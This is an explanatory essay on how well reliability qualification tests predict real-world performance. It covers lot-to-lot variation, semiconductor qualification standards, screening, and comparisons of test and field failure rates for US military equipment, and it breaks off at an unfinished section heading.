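Falk and Meeker say that testing by variables needs more units than counting does, which seems to contradict Benedict because their aims differ. Falk and Meeker want to show 90 percent reliability, for which counting takes only 29 units, and also to learn how life changes with strain. They compare two plans for an imaginary valve part that must survive 600 million cycles at 0.25 percent strain, one with 40 units and one with 30, each spread over four levels of strain. They simulated each plan five times, and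 both passed every time. However, the simulations drew their data from the same kind of curve that the analysis then fitted, so they show only whether the plan has enough units if the curve is right, not whether the curve itself is right. Falk and Meeker therefore advise checking early results against the predictions before starting the full test.

Both plans also run ten units for the full 600 million cycles at the strain expected in use, and all ten must survive. By the zero-failure rule, those ten alone demonstrate 74 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, with no assumption about the shape of the tail. Raising the demonstrated reliability from 74 to 90 percent depends on the fitted curve.

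## When production lots differ from the units tested

The zero-failure formula treats tested units and shipped units as draws from one population. But factories make units in lots, and a mistake in mixing a batch of solder paste, firing a furnace load of capacitors or etching a box of silicon wafers affects the entire lot. Two units from the same lot therefore tend to be more alike than two units made months apart. If a buyer takes all its test units from one lot, testing the hundredth adds very little to what the buyer knows about next month's production.

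To measure this, statisticians divide the variation among units into variation between lots, meaning differences between lot averages, and variation within lots, meaning differences among units made together. The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between lots:

ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

where *B* is the variance between lots and *W* the average variance within them. If ρ is 0, all lots have the same average and it doesn't matter which ones the sample comes from. If ρ is 1, the units in a lot are identical, and testing a second one from the same lot is a waste of money.

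For a sample of *n* units, taken *m* at a time from different lots, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independently drawn units that would estimate the average quality of the whole process equally well.

### One bad lot in twenty

Suppose that in 19 lots out of 20, 0.1 percent of units are defective, while in the twentieth 20 percent are. This resembles the shipments Benedict had in mind, mostly good with an occasional bad one. Suppose also that lots are the same size and that the test finds every defect. Then:

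average defect rate = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01095

*B* = 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.001)² = 0.00188

*B* + *W* = 0.01095 × (1 − 0.01095) = 0.01083

ρ = 0.00188 / 0.01083 = 0.174

A correlation of 0.174 means that if a randomly chosen unit fails, the next unit from the same lot has an 18 percent chance of failing too, compared with 1.1 percent for a unit from a lot chosen at random.

The manufacturer qualifies the product by testing 100 units, all from one lot. That lot is probably good, and if so, there is about a 90 percent chance that all 100 units pass. If they do, the usual formula gives a reliability of at least 97 percent at 95 percent confidence. But one in 20 later lots is only 80 percent reliable, and a customer whose whole order comes from such a lot will find about one unit in five defective.

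The claim of 97 percent happens to be true of the average over all lots, since the process as a whole is 98.9 percent reliable, but the test did little to establish that. Suppose one lot in five were bad instead of one in 20. The average reliability would be 95.9 percent, and the claim would be false. If the manufacturer drew its 100 units independently from the whole output, all of them would pass less than 2 percent of the time. If it drew them from a single lot, all of them would pass 72 percent of the time, so the 95 percent confidence level would no longer describe how often the procedure gives a correct bound.

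The effective sample size in the original example is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.174), or about 5.5. Testing more units from that lot hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.8. This figure measures how precisely a sample estimates the average, so putting 5.5 into the zero-failure formula would give only a rough guide. The 100 passes are still excellent evidence about the tested lot itself, since a lot with 20 percent defective units would pass all 100 tests only about twice in ten billion tries.

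To learn whether the process produces bad lots, the manufacturer has to sample multiple lots. The zero-failure formula applies again, with lots in place of units. If 5 percent of lots are bad, the chance that *k* lots are all good is 0.95^*k*, which first drops below 5 percent at *k* = 59. The manufacturer therefore needs samples from 59 lots to have a 95 percent chance of catching a bad one, provided each sample is large enough to expose a bad lot. With only five units per lot, a sample from a bad lot includes a failure about two-thirds of the time, and the number of lots rises to 88. With one unit per lot, it rises to 299, although that plan uses the fewest units in total.

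A factory that makes one lot a week takes more than a year to make 59 lots. A qualification test before release can't include lots made later, however well the manufacturer plans it, so the manufacturer has to keep collecting evidence while it ships.

### Which units reach the test

Yang (2013) gives several reasons why demonstration tests mislead. Engineers often test hand-built prototypes, and even units from a pilot run show little of the variation between lots that full production will bring. The samples are also too small to reveal all the ways a product can fail.

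A hand-built prototype could be better or worse than a production unit. A skilled technician may notice a badly seated connector that a machine would miss, or may introduce faults that a machine would not. Engineers usually can't tell which effect is larger until production starts. A pilot run uses the production line, but typically for only a few days, with one delivery of each material and the same workers throughout. Its lots may look very consistent simply because conditions had no time to change.

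A small test sample can miss most of a product's failure modes. Suppose a product can fail in five independent ways, each affecting 1 percent of units, so that nearly 5 percent of units fail. A sample of 30 units has about a 26 percent chance of revealing any particular mode and about a 1 in 800 chance of revealing all five. In about 22 percent of such samples, no unit fails. Engineers who find and correct one mode may believe they have fixed the product when four others remain.

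Sometimes only prototypes are available for testing. Hijawi and Guo (2017) note in *Effective reliability demonstration using controlled prototype* that random sampling from a large population may be impossible during design verification, because the tooling is not yet final and only a limited number of parts exist. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* distinguishes two uses of such tests. In the first, engineers apply severe stress to find the causes of failure and then change the design or the manufacturing process. Most people in the field consider this useful. In the second, engineers claim to demonstrate a reliability figure, in extreme cases by testing a minimal number of units that often come from a pre-production lot.

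Engineers can use a prototype to find design faults, because production units share them. To estimate reliability, engineers need to know how production units vary, and they can't measure that before the factory has made any.

### Transistors under radiation

The amount of variation between lots depends on the product, and manufacturers rarely publish the data. Parts for spacecraft are an exception, because their buyers test samples from many lots for resistance to radiation. *Statistical Methods for Large Flight Lots and Ultra-high Reliability Applications* (Ladbury and Gorelick, 2005), by a NASA physicist and a Boeing engineer, pooled results from Boeing's database. A laboratory had exposed 4 to 20 parts from each lot to gamma rays and measured how their electrical properties changed with the dose. The test conditions were the same throughout, so differences in results between lots came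 mostly from the parts themselves.

One of the parts was the 2N2907, a common transistor. Radiation reduces a transistor's gain, the factor by which it amplifies a current. After a large dose, the change in gain was similar within each lot but differed greatly between lots. Lots were most uniform when all their parts came from a single wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. On the scale that Ladbury and Gorelick used, the standard deviation was about 2.1 within single-wafer lots and 6.8 within lots drawn from several wafers. A sample that seems to represent a whole lot may therefore represent only one of its wafers.

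Ladbury and Gorelick offer a plausible physical explanation. A process change specific to one lot shifts that lot's average, while ordinary process tolerances produce the spread within it. This suggests that engineers can test a few parts from the lot that will fly to estimate its average, and take the spread from archived data on earlier lots.

This works because a small sample estimates the average much better than the spread. If the measurements are normally distributed, four parts are enough to estimate the average to within one standard deviation with 90 percent confidence, and nine parts are enough at 99 percent. Estimates of the spread made separately from each single-wafer lot ranged from 0.15 to 5.3. Some of that variation may be real, but much of it must be small-sample noise. An engineer who had only the lot with the 0.15 estimate would have expected its parts to be practically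 identical.

For some parts in the archive, even a sample from the right lot predicts the rest of the lot poorly. After irradiation, leakage current in the 2N5019 transistor varied by a factor of up to 320 within some lots. In another transistor, the 2N2658, the change in gain varied by a factor of more than 32 across the data. Extreme values in the pooled 2N2658 data were much more common than under a normal distribution, but an engineer looking at only one lot could have dismissed the few there as outliers. A safety margin doesn't solve this, since some parts may exceed any margin the designer chooses.

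In other cases, most parts form one group and a minority behave differently. Ladbury and Gorelick cite a test of a large lot of 108A amplifiers in which about 1 percent changed abnormally. A sample of 20 would miss such parts about four times in five. They also cite the LM111, a chip that compares two voltages. It showed two distinct responses to radiation within a single wafer lot. Later work traced the difference to the heat that parts were exposed to after wafer fabrication, which engineers could then control.

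The RH1014 amplifier, by contrast, showed no sign of a second group or a thick tail among the archive's 158 parts from 38 lot samples. Ladbury and Gorelick conclude with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1.5 percent of the parts have any such problem. They suggest that a design margin of five times the expected dose could provide the same assurance as a very demanding reliability requirement, but warn that a later change in the process could undermine that assurance.

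The 1.5 percent figure is fair if abnormal parts occur at random in all lots. If the abnormality affected whole lots, as in the worked example, the sample size would be 38 lots, and by the same formula nearly 6 percent of lots could be abnormal. That figure also assumes that about four parts per lot are enough to recognise an abnormal lot. The sample is still much better evidence than the usual qualification sample, because it comes from so many lots.

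### Sampling several lots

JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), from the semiconductor industry's main standards body, requires manufacturers to test roughly equal numbers of parts from at least three nonconsecutive lots, where applicable. Consecutive lots could share a delivery of material or a badly adjusted machine. The manufacturer must make the parts at the production site with the production process and put them through the normal burn-in and screening, which excludes hand-built prototypes.

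The car industry's standard for chips, AEC-Q100, follows the same pattern. According to *Commercial Parts Technology Qualification Processes* (Cooper, 2013), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the standard requires at least 77 parts from each of three lots for the high-temperature operating test and most of the environmental tests. A separate test for early failures requires at least 800 parts from each of three lots. A few tests, such as high-temperature storage, require only 45 parts from one lot.

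JEDEC says that no failures among 231 parts, 77 from each of three lots, demonstrates a defect rate of at most 1 percent at 90 percent confidence. The process in the worked example has an average defect rate of 1.1 percent, yet it passes this test 68 percent of the time. It would pass less than 10 percent of the time if defects were spread evenly across lots. The three lots are all good in 86 percent of cases, and when they are, all 231 parts usually pass.

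The following figures, all for that example, compare ways of choosing the sample:

| Sample | Total units | Effective sample size | Chance of including a bad lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units from 1 lot | 100 | 5.5 | 5% |
| 77 units from each of 3 lots | 231 | 16 | 14% |
| 800 units from each of 3 lots | 2,400 | 17 | 14% |
| 5 units from each of 20 lots | 100 | 59 | 64% |
| 1 unit from each of 100 lots | 100 | 100 | 99% |

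Going from 77 to 800 units per lot multiplies the cost by ten and adds one unit to the effective sample size. The larger test is meant to measure a low rate of early failures in lots of ordinary quality, which requires thousands of parts. But it is hardly better than the smaller test at revealing an occasional bad lot. Testing five units from each of twenty lots would be far better, but a manufacturer that has made only three lots can't do that.

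Three lots are enough to expose common problems. If half of all lots were bad, a sample of three would include at least one bad lot seven times out of eight. The rule can therefore reasonably be seen as a check that the factory doesn't usually make bad lots. JEDEC doesn't claim much more. Its standard calls the tests a baseline, allows other appropriate means of assessing manufacturing variability, and states that projecting failure rates usually requires larger samples than qualification does.

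The standard also relaxes the rule in several situations. Manufacturers can qualify a family of similar parts together, then qualify a new or redesigned member with a single lot. For a unique and expensive component, they may use a third of the usual sample. The 2018 edition lists smaller samples that demonstrate the same 1 percent defect rate at a lower confidence level. For example, testing 90 parts without a failure demonstrates it at 60 percent confidence.

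Manufacturers may also use data from similar products. JEDEC's 2009 edition gives an example in which 700 parts with up to three failures satisfy a requirement of no failures among 230. The two results are about equally strong evidence if parts fail independently. For the reasons above, the number of lots the 700 parts come from matters at least as much as the number of parts.

These rules all reduce testing by treating similar parts as one population. That is often reasonable, since parts made on the same line share many of their possible faults. But a qualification report may look like evidence about one chip when most of its results came from similar chips.

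### Control charts

After qualification, the manufacturer can monitor the production process with Shewhart control charts. Workers usually draw limits three standard errors above and below the process's usual average, and look for a cause when a sample's average falls outside them. If the process has not changed and the measurements follow the normal distribution, about one sample average in 370 falls outside the limits by chance.

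A control chart detects large shifts in the process average quickly and small ones slowly. With five units per sample, the next point has a 93 percent chance of falling outside the limits after a shift of two standard deviations, but only a 22 percent chance after a shift of one. Workers need four or five samples on average to detect the smaller shift, and the factory may ship a good deal of product in the meantime.

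A chart can show changes only in what workers measure. The heat that altered the LM111 came after wafer fabrication, so a chart of measurements on the finished wafer would have looked normal. Averages also hide rare defects, such as a crack in one bracket out of 100.

Guidelines from the Automotive Electronics Council, which publishes AEC-Q100, apply the same idea to whole lots. As Cooper describes them, the manufacturer uses data from at least six lots to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the yield, which is the number of good chips per wafer. It does the same for each important type of electrical failure. It then sets limits at three and four standard deviations and looks for lots outside them because, empirically, lots with an unusually low yield tend to be of poor quality generally and can cause serious reliability problems in use.

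This partly solves the problem of the 59 lots, because the manufacturer gets a result from every lot without extra tests. In the worked example, the bad lot would stand out immediately if its defects affected the electrical test. If the defects appeared only after 500 hours of operation, the yield might be normal, and the manufacturer would have to rely on whatever association exists between low yield and early failure.

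Chen thinks production volume should determine which control a buyer relies on. Manufacturers can establish the reliability of parts made in large numbers by qualifying large samples and continuously monitoring the process, while screening matters most for parts made in small numbers. She defines an "established" commercial part as one whose process has been stable for at least a year and which has sold over a million units, counting all parts that share its datasheet. The manufacturer must also test every part electrically, use statistical process control on the production line and show a consistent yield.

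Requiring a stable year of production in effect requires that lots have varied little. This gives the buyer evidence from dozens of lots, which no test on a few parts before release could provide. But the buyer still has to trust the manufacturer's account of that year, because commercial manufacturers disclose little about their processes. Production could also change the month after a stable year.

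### Testing a sample from every lot

Lot acceptance testing is the most direct way to address the problem in the example. Testing 14 units from every lot protects customers much better than testing 100 units from the first lot. If the manufacturer rejects every lot in which any of the 14 fails, it catches 96 percent of bad lots and rejects about one good lot in 70. Among the lots it ships, about one in 430 is bad, compared with one in 20 without this testing, and the share of defective units falls from 1.1 to 0.15 percent.

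Lot acceptance helps only when lots differ in quality. If every lot had the same defect rate, rejected lots would be no worse than accepted ones, and inspectors would be discarding lots by chance. Lot acceptance is most useful when quality jumps from one lot to the next, so it complements a chart that detects gradual change.

A 14-unit test passes most moderately bad lots. A lot with 1 percent defective units, ten times the normal rate, has an 87 percent chance of passing, and the test would need 299 units to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Lot testing is also limited by time. Inspectors can measure a voltage in a second, but a 1,000-hour life test would hold up each lot for six weeks and use up the units tested. Manufacturers therefore tend to run short tests on each lot and save the long ones for qualification, so production lots go largely unchecked for failures that develop slowly.

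Some buyers accept the delay. Cooper describes a procedure from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for plastic-packaged commercial chips. Engineers do all their screening and qualification on the flight lot, which supplies the spacecraft's own parts, and ask the manufacturer for little data. Their tests include running 22 parts for 1,000 or 1,500 hours, depending on how much risk the mission can take, and putting 22 through repeated temperature cycles. They test the flight lot because, according to another NASA guide that Cooper cites, different lots from the same commercial manufacturer are not guaranteed to be equally acceptable.

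Testing 22 parts with no failures demonstrates 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. That is modest for a spacecraft, but it applies to the parts that will fly. NASA's result is therefore more relevant than that of a chip buyer who relies on tests of 231 parts from three old lots, but NASA has to pay for new tests with each purchase.

*MIL-PRF-19500P*, a US military specification for semiconductor devices, requires manufacturers that supply bare chips, or dies, to evaluate a sample of dies from each wafer lot. They must also test every die electrically and remove all that fail. Manufacturers choose the test limits, which must ensure compliance with the specification sheet.

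### Screening, with a limit on rejects

As part of the Goddard procedure, engineers burn in every part for 240 hours at 125 °C, or longer at lower temperatures, and take electrical measurements before and after. For most space systems, they reject the whole lot, including the parts that passed, if more than 5 percent fail. The limit is 10 percent for projects that accept more risk.

When a lot's burn-in failure rate exceeds the limit, the manufacturer also discards the parts that passed, because a high failure rate is evidence that more of the survivors are defective. Suppose burn-in catches four-fifths of the defective units in the worked example. In a good lot, it removes 0.08 percent of units and leaves 0.02 percent of the survivors defective. In a bad lot, it removes 16 percent and leaves 4.8 percent defective, over 200 times the share in the good lot. Without the limit, the manufacturer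 would ship the bad lot's survivors as screened parts, and customers could not tell them from the survivors of a good lot.

The limit is less effective for small lots. In a lot of 50, a 5 percent limit allows two rejects, and the bad lot passes about 1 percent of the time. In a lot of 20, it allows one reject, and the bad lot passes 15 percent of the time.

Engineers can also screen out parts that work but have unusual measurements. Cooper says that JPL plots the electrical measurements from burn-in and removes statistical outliers without relying on the manufacturer's limits, which are often set wide to raise the yield. The automotive guidelines similarly recommend removing parts more than six standard deviations from the main group. There is some evidence that abnormal parts are riskier. Cooper reports that Intel found burn-in failure rates about ten times higher among chips it had identified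 as risky than among the rest.

Screening assumes that weak parts differ visibly from good ones. Chen likewise says that it assumes two separate populations. The 2N2658 transistor doesn't satisfy that assumption, because its results form one long tail with no obvious cutoff between weak and good parts.

A screen must also match the way parts fail. JPL doesn't use temperature cycling as a screen because the damage builds up over many cycles, and no part in JPL's tests failed in the first 100 cycles. JPL has also never found a failure by X-raying parts for displaced wires, although the Goddard procedure calls for it, and a screen that finds no failures adds cost without removing any parts. The phrase "100 percent screened" is therefore uninformative unless the buyer knows what the screen can detect and how many parts it rejected.

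### Requalification and conformity of production

JEDEC requires requalification after any change to the product or process that could affect form, fit, function, quality or reliability, and gives guidelines on which tests to run for each type of change. A part that fails during requalification can still be requalified if the manufacturer finds the root cause, demonstrates a correction and contains the problem until the correction is in place. AEC-Q100 has a similar table linking process changes to tests.

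For example, the chipmaker onsemi did a requalification in 2021 after it moved wafer production to another plant. The report lists no failures among 231 parts (three lots of 77) after 1,000 hours of operation at 150 °C, but onsemi carried that result over from a similar part. It also carried over the results of two humidity tests and relied on generic data for early failures. The report also lists no failures among 231 parts after 500 temperature cycles, and it doesn't refer to another part for that result.

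The rules allow manufacturers to move production without repeating every test on every chip in a family, which would be very expensive. Whether skipping tests is safe depends on whether the differences between the parts affect how they fail. An engineer has to judge that before seeing any data on the new combination of part and plant.

Requalification also begins only when someone recognises that a change has happened and could matter. No one repeats the tests if a supplier's supplier alters a chemical without telling anyone, or if a worn machine drifts too slowly to prompt a decision. The manufacturer then relies on control charts and lot tests to detect the change. Even a known change can be hard to assess under pressure. Samsung's replacement Galaxy Note 7 phones, for example, used another supplier's batteries, and some of them also caught fire.

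European vehicle regulation makes continued checking a legal condition of approval. Under type approval, an authority approves a type of vehicle based on tests of a representative example, and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles of that type without submitting each one. In return, the manufacturer must ensure conformity of production by maintaining a quality system, testing vehicles or components from the line at intervals, and keeping records that the authority can inspect. The authority can order further tests, and it can withdraw the approval if production departs from the approved type.

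These rules give an outside body the right to inspect production after the first test, which an ordinary buyer of components may not have. Inspections can reveal that a factory has begun to fit a cheaper part or has let its tolerances slip. They seldom catch a rare defect, because the sample of cars is small. They also compare production cars with the approved type, so a car that shares a design fault with that type still conforms.

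## Test results compared with service records of the same equipment

The most direct way to judge a qualification test is to compare its result with the same equipment's later reliability in service. Buyers can do this only if they kept both figures and measured them in roughly the same way. The US armed forces have published several such comparisons, because they write a required mean time between failures (MTBF) into contracts and also log repairs in the field.

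In January 1972 the US General Accounting Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent the Secretary of the Air Force a letter titled *Procedures Used by the Air Force To Achieve Reliability in Aviation Equipment*. The Air Force was accepting equipment from contractors on the strength of reliability tests, and GAO wanted to know why so much of it then broke down. It found "little, or no, direct correlation" between reliability in tests and in operation. Its main example was the bomb navigation system of the A-7D attack aircraft:

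| Subsystem | MTBF required in the test (hours) | MTBF in service (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon delivery computer | 650 | 95 | 6.8 |
| Forward-looking radar | 125 | 20 | 6.3 |
| Doppler radar | 250 | 48 | 5.2 |
| Inertial measurement unit | 325 | 77 | 4.2 |
| Head-up display | 350 | about 85 | about 4 |
| Air data computer | 500 | 175 | 2.9 |

The forward-looking radar had not yet passed its test when GAO did its review, so its 20-hour figure is not evidence against testing. The other five had passed theirs. If failures follow an exponential distribution and any one of the five can spoil a mission, the requirements imply 74 hours between failures for the group, but the figure in service was about 16.

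The required MTBF is only the minimum each subsystem had to demonstrate, and some may have far exceeded it in the test. If so, their drop from test to service was even larger than the table shows.

Chance can't explain a drop this large. If the Air Force had tested the Doppler radar under the plan described earlier, which lasts 7.9 times the minimum MTBF and allows five failures, the radars would have failed about 41 times at a rate of one failure every 48 hours. The chance of five or fewer failures is below one in 100 billion. The radars in the test must have failed less often than those in service, unless someone counted failures differently or excused the contractor from part of the test. An official at Air Force Systems Command, which bought the equipment, told GAO that important test requirements were sometimes waived.

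GAO's phrase about correlation is odd given its own table. Subsystems with higher requirements lasted longer in service, except that the two best computers swapped places. The rank correlation across the five subsystems that passed is 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. Five subsystems on one aircraft are too few to show much, and whoever set the requirements presumably knew that radars break more often than computers. Still, these figures suggest that the requirements predicted fairly well which subsystems would be more reliable, even though they predicted very poorly how many hours each would run.

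### Two opinions inside the Air Force

GAO expected equipment to do somewhat worse in service than in tests, because maintenance, missions, users' skill and connections with other equipment all affect reliability. But it thought these factors could not fully explain the differences, and it also blamed weaknesses in the tests. The Systems Command official agreed, saying the main reasons test and service figures did not correlate were that the tests did not simulate the environment or check that components worked with other equipment.

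Staff at Air Force Logistics Command, which maintained the equipment, were more optimistic. They believed that the results of properly planned and administered tests would correlate with reliability in service, and that reliability averaged over many units could come within 20 to 30 percent of the figure specified in the test. They cited a study of the Navy's P-3C aircraft by Air Research, Incorporated, which found that in most cases the equipment achieved the minimum acceptable reliability in operation when good test plans were implemented and enforced.

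The P-3C result shows that large gaps are not inevitable, but it is harder to judge how much it supports testing. "The majority of cases" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent, and people may be more likely to call a test plan good after the equipment has done well. The P-3C is also a large patrol aircraft that spends long hours in steady flight, whereas an A-7D dives, turns hard and drops bombs. Conditions in a test chamber may be closer to those on a patrol aircraft. The range of 20 to 30 percent was the staff's opinion about what could happen, given while the A-7D's equipment was missing by a factor of three to seven.

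GAO agreed that better tests would narrow the gap, but it preferred that the Air Force accept equipment only after the equipment had proved reliable in actual use as well as in the laboratory. It also recommended procedures to ensure that test and operational MTBFs correlated and that predictions fell within known confidence limits.

In the 1960s, ARINC Research Corporation had already tried to make predictions of this kind from acceptance tests, using multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The factors included the results of AGREE tests, the type of equipment, the method of data collection, and a combined measure of environment, mission and application. A committee of the Electronic Industries Association surveyed manufacturers at about the same time, but the answers covered so many types of equipment, missions and test methods that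 the samples were too small for detailed analysis.

A regression with few items and many factors can fit past data well and still predict badly. ARINC considered that the method of data collection could itself change the reliability figure, which seems the most useful part of its approach. Later work on Air Force records suggests that this change could be large.

### Flying hours and operating hours

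*Relationship Between Manufacturing Yields and Field Failure Rates of Electronic Equipment* (Jones and Pearson, 1983), a study for the Air Force, examined how manufacturers and maintenance crews calculated mean time between failures. A manufacturer knows how long each unit ran in the test, but the Air Force had no such record for units in service. It estimated their operating time by multiplying the aircraft's flying hours by an estimated "use factor", then divided the result by the number of failures reported over three months. The use factor was 1 for every unit in the study, as though equipment ran only while the aircraft was in the air.

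Crews switch equipment on for ground checks, maintenance and taxiing as well as flight. Engineers elsewhere in the Air Force typically assumed between 1.5 and 2.7 operating hours per flying hour. The Air Force's records count flying hours, while a manufacturer's count operating hours, so a unit that runs two hours for each hour of flight will appear half as reliable in the Air Force's records even if it fails at the same rate. Jones and Pearson reported that the Air Force's operational MTBF was typically about half the test MTBF. The difference in hours could account for nearly all of that gap.

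On the F-15, for example, the transponder that identifies the aircraft as friendly failed once every 227 flying hours. It ran for 2.2 hours per flying hour, so its mean time between failures was 499 operating hours. An Air Force table gives two laboratory figures for it, 762 and 662 hours. The higher one is 3.4 times the service figure in flying hours, but only 1.5 times the figure in operating hours.

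GAO did not specify which kind of hours it used for the A-7D. If it used flying hours, the weapon delivery computer would still be 2.5 times worse in service than its requirement, even after the largest usual conversion, while the air data computer would be within about 10 percent of its requirement.

The same F-15 table has field and laboratory figures for 20 items, with the field figures already converted to operating hours. Thirteen items did worse in the field than in any laboratory figure, three fell between their two laboratory figures, and four did better in the field than in either. The instrument landing system ran 1,794 hours between failures in the field, compared with 1,135 and 1,184 in the laboratory. At the other extreme, one item ran 59 hours in the field, compared with 1,789 and 2,522 in the laboratory. The rank correlation between field and laboratory figures across the list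 is about 0.5 with either laboratory figure, which is well above zero but much weaker than in GAO's six rows.

The F-15's laboratory tests gave some indication of which equipment would do well in service. But a planner who halved every laboratory figure to allow for service conditions would still have been badly wrong about many items.

### What counts as a failure

Manufacturers and the Air Force also counted different events as failures. Jones and Pearson noted that manufacturers could exclude certain test failures as unrelated to the equipment's reliability, and thought this undermined the results. The Air Force counted field failures using codes that maintenance crews entered. Jones and Pearson cite an estimate that about 20 percent of unit failures have causes unconnected with operating time, such as damage during handling or storage. A test that runs units continuously and then ends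 will include few of these failures.

They also saw no explicit penalty for failing the tests they reviewed, because the manufacturer just repeated a failed test. A manufacturer with a large output could replace failed units with good ones, then rework the failed units and put them in a later lot, which would make the test figure too high. They described this as something the procedure allowed and did not report any cases of it.

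Service records can also overstate reliability. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1989) reported that almost half of 455 radar jammers the Air Force considered ready for combat had faults that unreliable test equipment had missed. Undetected faults aren't counted as failures, so the jammers' recorded MTBF would have been too high. The Defense Department disputed most of the report's findings, as GAO acknowledged in a follow-up two years later.

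Even when crews count in the same way, the same model of unit can have different failure rates in different places. Teledyne, which made the transponder, told Jones and Pearson that failures varied remarkably widely among the A-10, F-15 and F-16, which all carried it. Failure rates also differed between F-16s in Germany, where pilots used the transponder routinely, and F-16s in the United States, where they rarely did. A unit that stays switched off will look very reliable if all of its aircraft's flight hours count as operating time.

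### Developmental and operational tests

Since the 1980s the Pentagon has usually tested a major system twice before full production. In developmental testing, engineers and contractors find and correct faults. In operational testing, soldiers, sailors or pilots use production-representative equipment in conditions as close to the field as testers can arrange. An operational test is still short and covers only a few units, but it comes between the laboratory and service, and the same kinds of people score both tests.

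In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council panel examined a comparison of developmental and operational test results for 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. The analyst had chosen systems whose two tests took place relatively close together and reported the same reliability measure, some version of mean time between failures. This comparison is cleaner than GAO's because the design had less time to change and the units of measurement matched. The panel concluded that operational testing tends to give considerably lower reliability estimates than developmental testing, even when the developmental test comes late in the programme.

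It gave four likely reasons. Developmental tests use highly trained operators and leave out enemy systems and countermeasures. They often follow a script, so operators know what comes next. They also represent some of the system's functions only through modelling and simulation, which may be why problems at the connections between pieces of equipment often appear first in operational tests.

None of these four reasons involves differences between units, so a developmental test could use typical production units and still give an optimistic result for all of them.

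Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the panel the example of a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and drew its power from the base while contractor technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate. When analysts reweighted the results to match the mix of activities expected in real missions, the turret's share rose to 23.9 percent. In the operational test, military crews drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4 percent of the failure rate.

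These percentages understate the change because a share can't exceed 100%. For every 100 other failures, there were about 9 turret failures in the developmental test, 31 after reweighting and 153 in the operational test. Reweighting therefore accounts for a 3.6-fold increase. The motion, the power supply and the crew are the obvious candidates for the remaining increase of nearly fivefold.

Ellner's reweighting method is easiest to follow with terrain. Suppose a vehicle fails once every 100 hours on smooth ground and once every 20 hours on rough ground. If testers spend 10 percent of the time on rough ground, they will measure an MTBF of

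1 / (0.9 × 1/100 + 0.1 × 1/20) = 71 hours.

If missions take place on rough ground 80 percent of the time, the same vehicle has an MTBF of 24 hours in service. The threefold difference between test and service comes entirely from the terrain. An analyst who knows the proportion of rough ground in each can correct the test result by reweighting it, provided that the test included some rough ground and that the failures there resemble those in service. Reweighting cannot account for types of failure that did not occur in the test.

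Ellner also proposed using the gaps seen in earlier systems to adjust the estimate for a new one. He said a programme should aim above its required MTBF in developmental testing, because operational testing reveals new types of failure and makes known ones more frequent. The panel supported this but cautioned that the design also changes between tests. Past gaps would also have to be reasonably consistent to be useful, but in the F-15 table they ranged from almost four times better in the field to at least 30 times worse.

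### How many systems meet their requirements

The Pentagon has counted how many systems meet their reliability requirements in several ways. The National Research Council collected most of these counts, and the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), added another in DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010):

| Period | Systems or tests counted | Share that missed the requirement |
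|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of the most expensive programmes | 59% |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of the most expensive programmes | 80% |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of the most expensive Army programmes | about 67% |
| 1985 to about 2011 | 170 systems overseen by DOT&E | 30% |
| As of 2010 | Programmes then on DOT&E's list that had finished initial operational testing | 34% |
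| 2006–2011 | 52 systems reported to Congress | 50% |
| Fiscal 2011 | 15 systems reviewed by DOT&E | 60% |

These figures don't all describe the same group of systems. The 30 percent for 170 systems since 1985 can't be an average of the rows above it, and probably reflects different systems, a different definition of a miss, or later retests. A reader could use the table to argue that a third of systems are unreliable or that four-fifths are. The 52 systems are those mentioned earlier, all of which went into full production anyway.

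The shares do not necessarily show that developmental tests fail to predict operational ones, even though every system had some developmental testing first. The National Research Council traced most operational shortfalls to low reliability in the earliest stages of developmental testing, so in many cases the developmental tests had probably revealed the problem. The panel recommended that systems not enter operational testing until their estimated reliability reached the requirement, which suggests that programmes had not always waited. When a system fails both tests, the developmental test predicted the operational result correctly, but the programme went ahead despite it.

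The memo's attachment lists some supplier predictions that were far off. For one Army networking kit, the requirement was 112 hours between failures serious enough to abort use. The supplier predicted 1,615 hours, and soldiers got 33. For an unattended sensor designed for cities, the requirement was 105 hours, the prediction 4,187 and the result 25. DOT&E called these figures predictions, so they may have come from design calculations and should not count as cases where a qualification test failed to predict reliability.

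The attachment's most relevant case for production units is the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile. In 2007, five years after the decision to produce it, production missiles failed four times during four lot tests, and overall reliability was below 60 percent. DOT&E blamed faults in the satellite navigation and the fuse, production quality, and the contractor's method of calculating reliability. The contractor dropped a failure from the record once it thought it had corrected the cause, so a missile that failed eight of 20 firings would be rated 100 percent reliable if engineers believed they had fixed all eight causes. DOT&E compared this to judging a driver only by unpaid speeding tickets. The Pentagon stopped buying the missile until the problems were corrected.

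In January 2015 the office still described a "poor track record" on reliability requirements, according to C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DoD systems* (2015). Its more recent summaries count how many systems have "operational suitability", which covers reliability, availability, maintenance, safety, training and other matters. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 3 of the 13 systems assessed as suitable, compared with 77 of 159 over the previous nine years. If the true share were still 48 percent, a group of 13 would contain three or fewer suitable systems about 6 percent of the time, so the fall may be partly chance. The other ten systems had problems with reliability, availability, safety and training, and a system can be unsuitable without breaking down often.

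DOT&E also judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. One reason it gave for the other ten was that the tested systems did not represent the fielded ones. Testing at this stage is meant to come closest to service, yet it had the same weakness as qualifying a product on hand-built prototypes.

### Separating the units from the conditions

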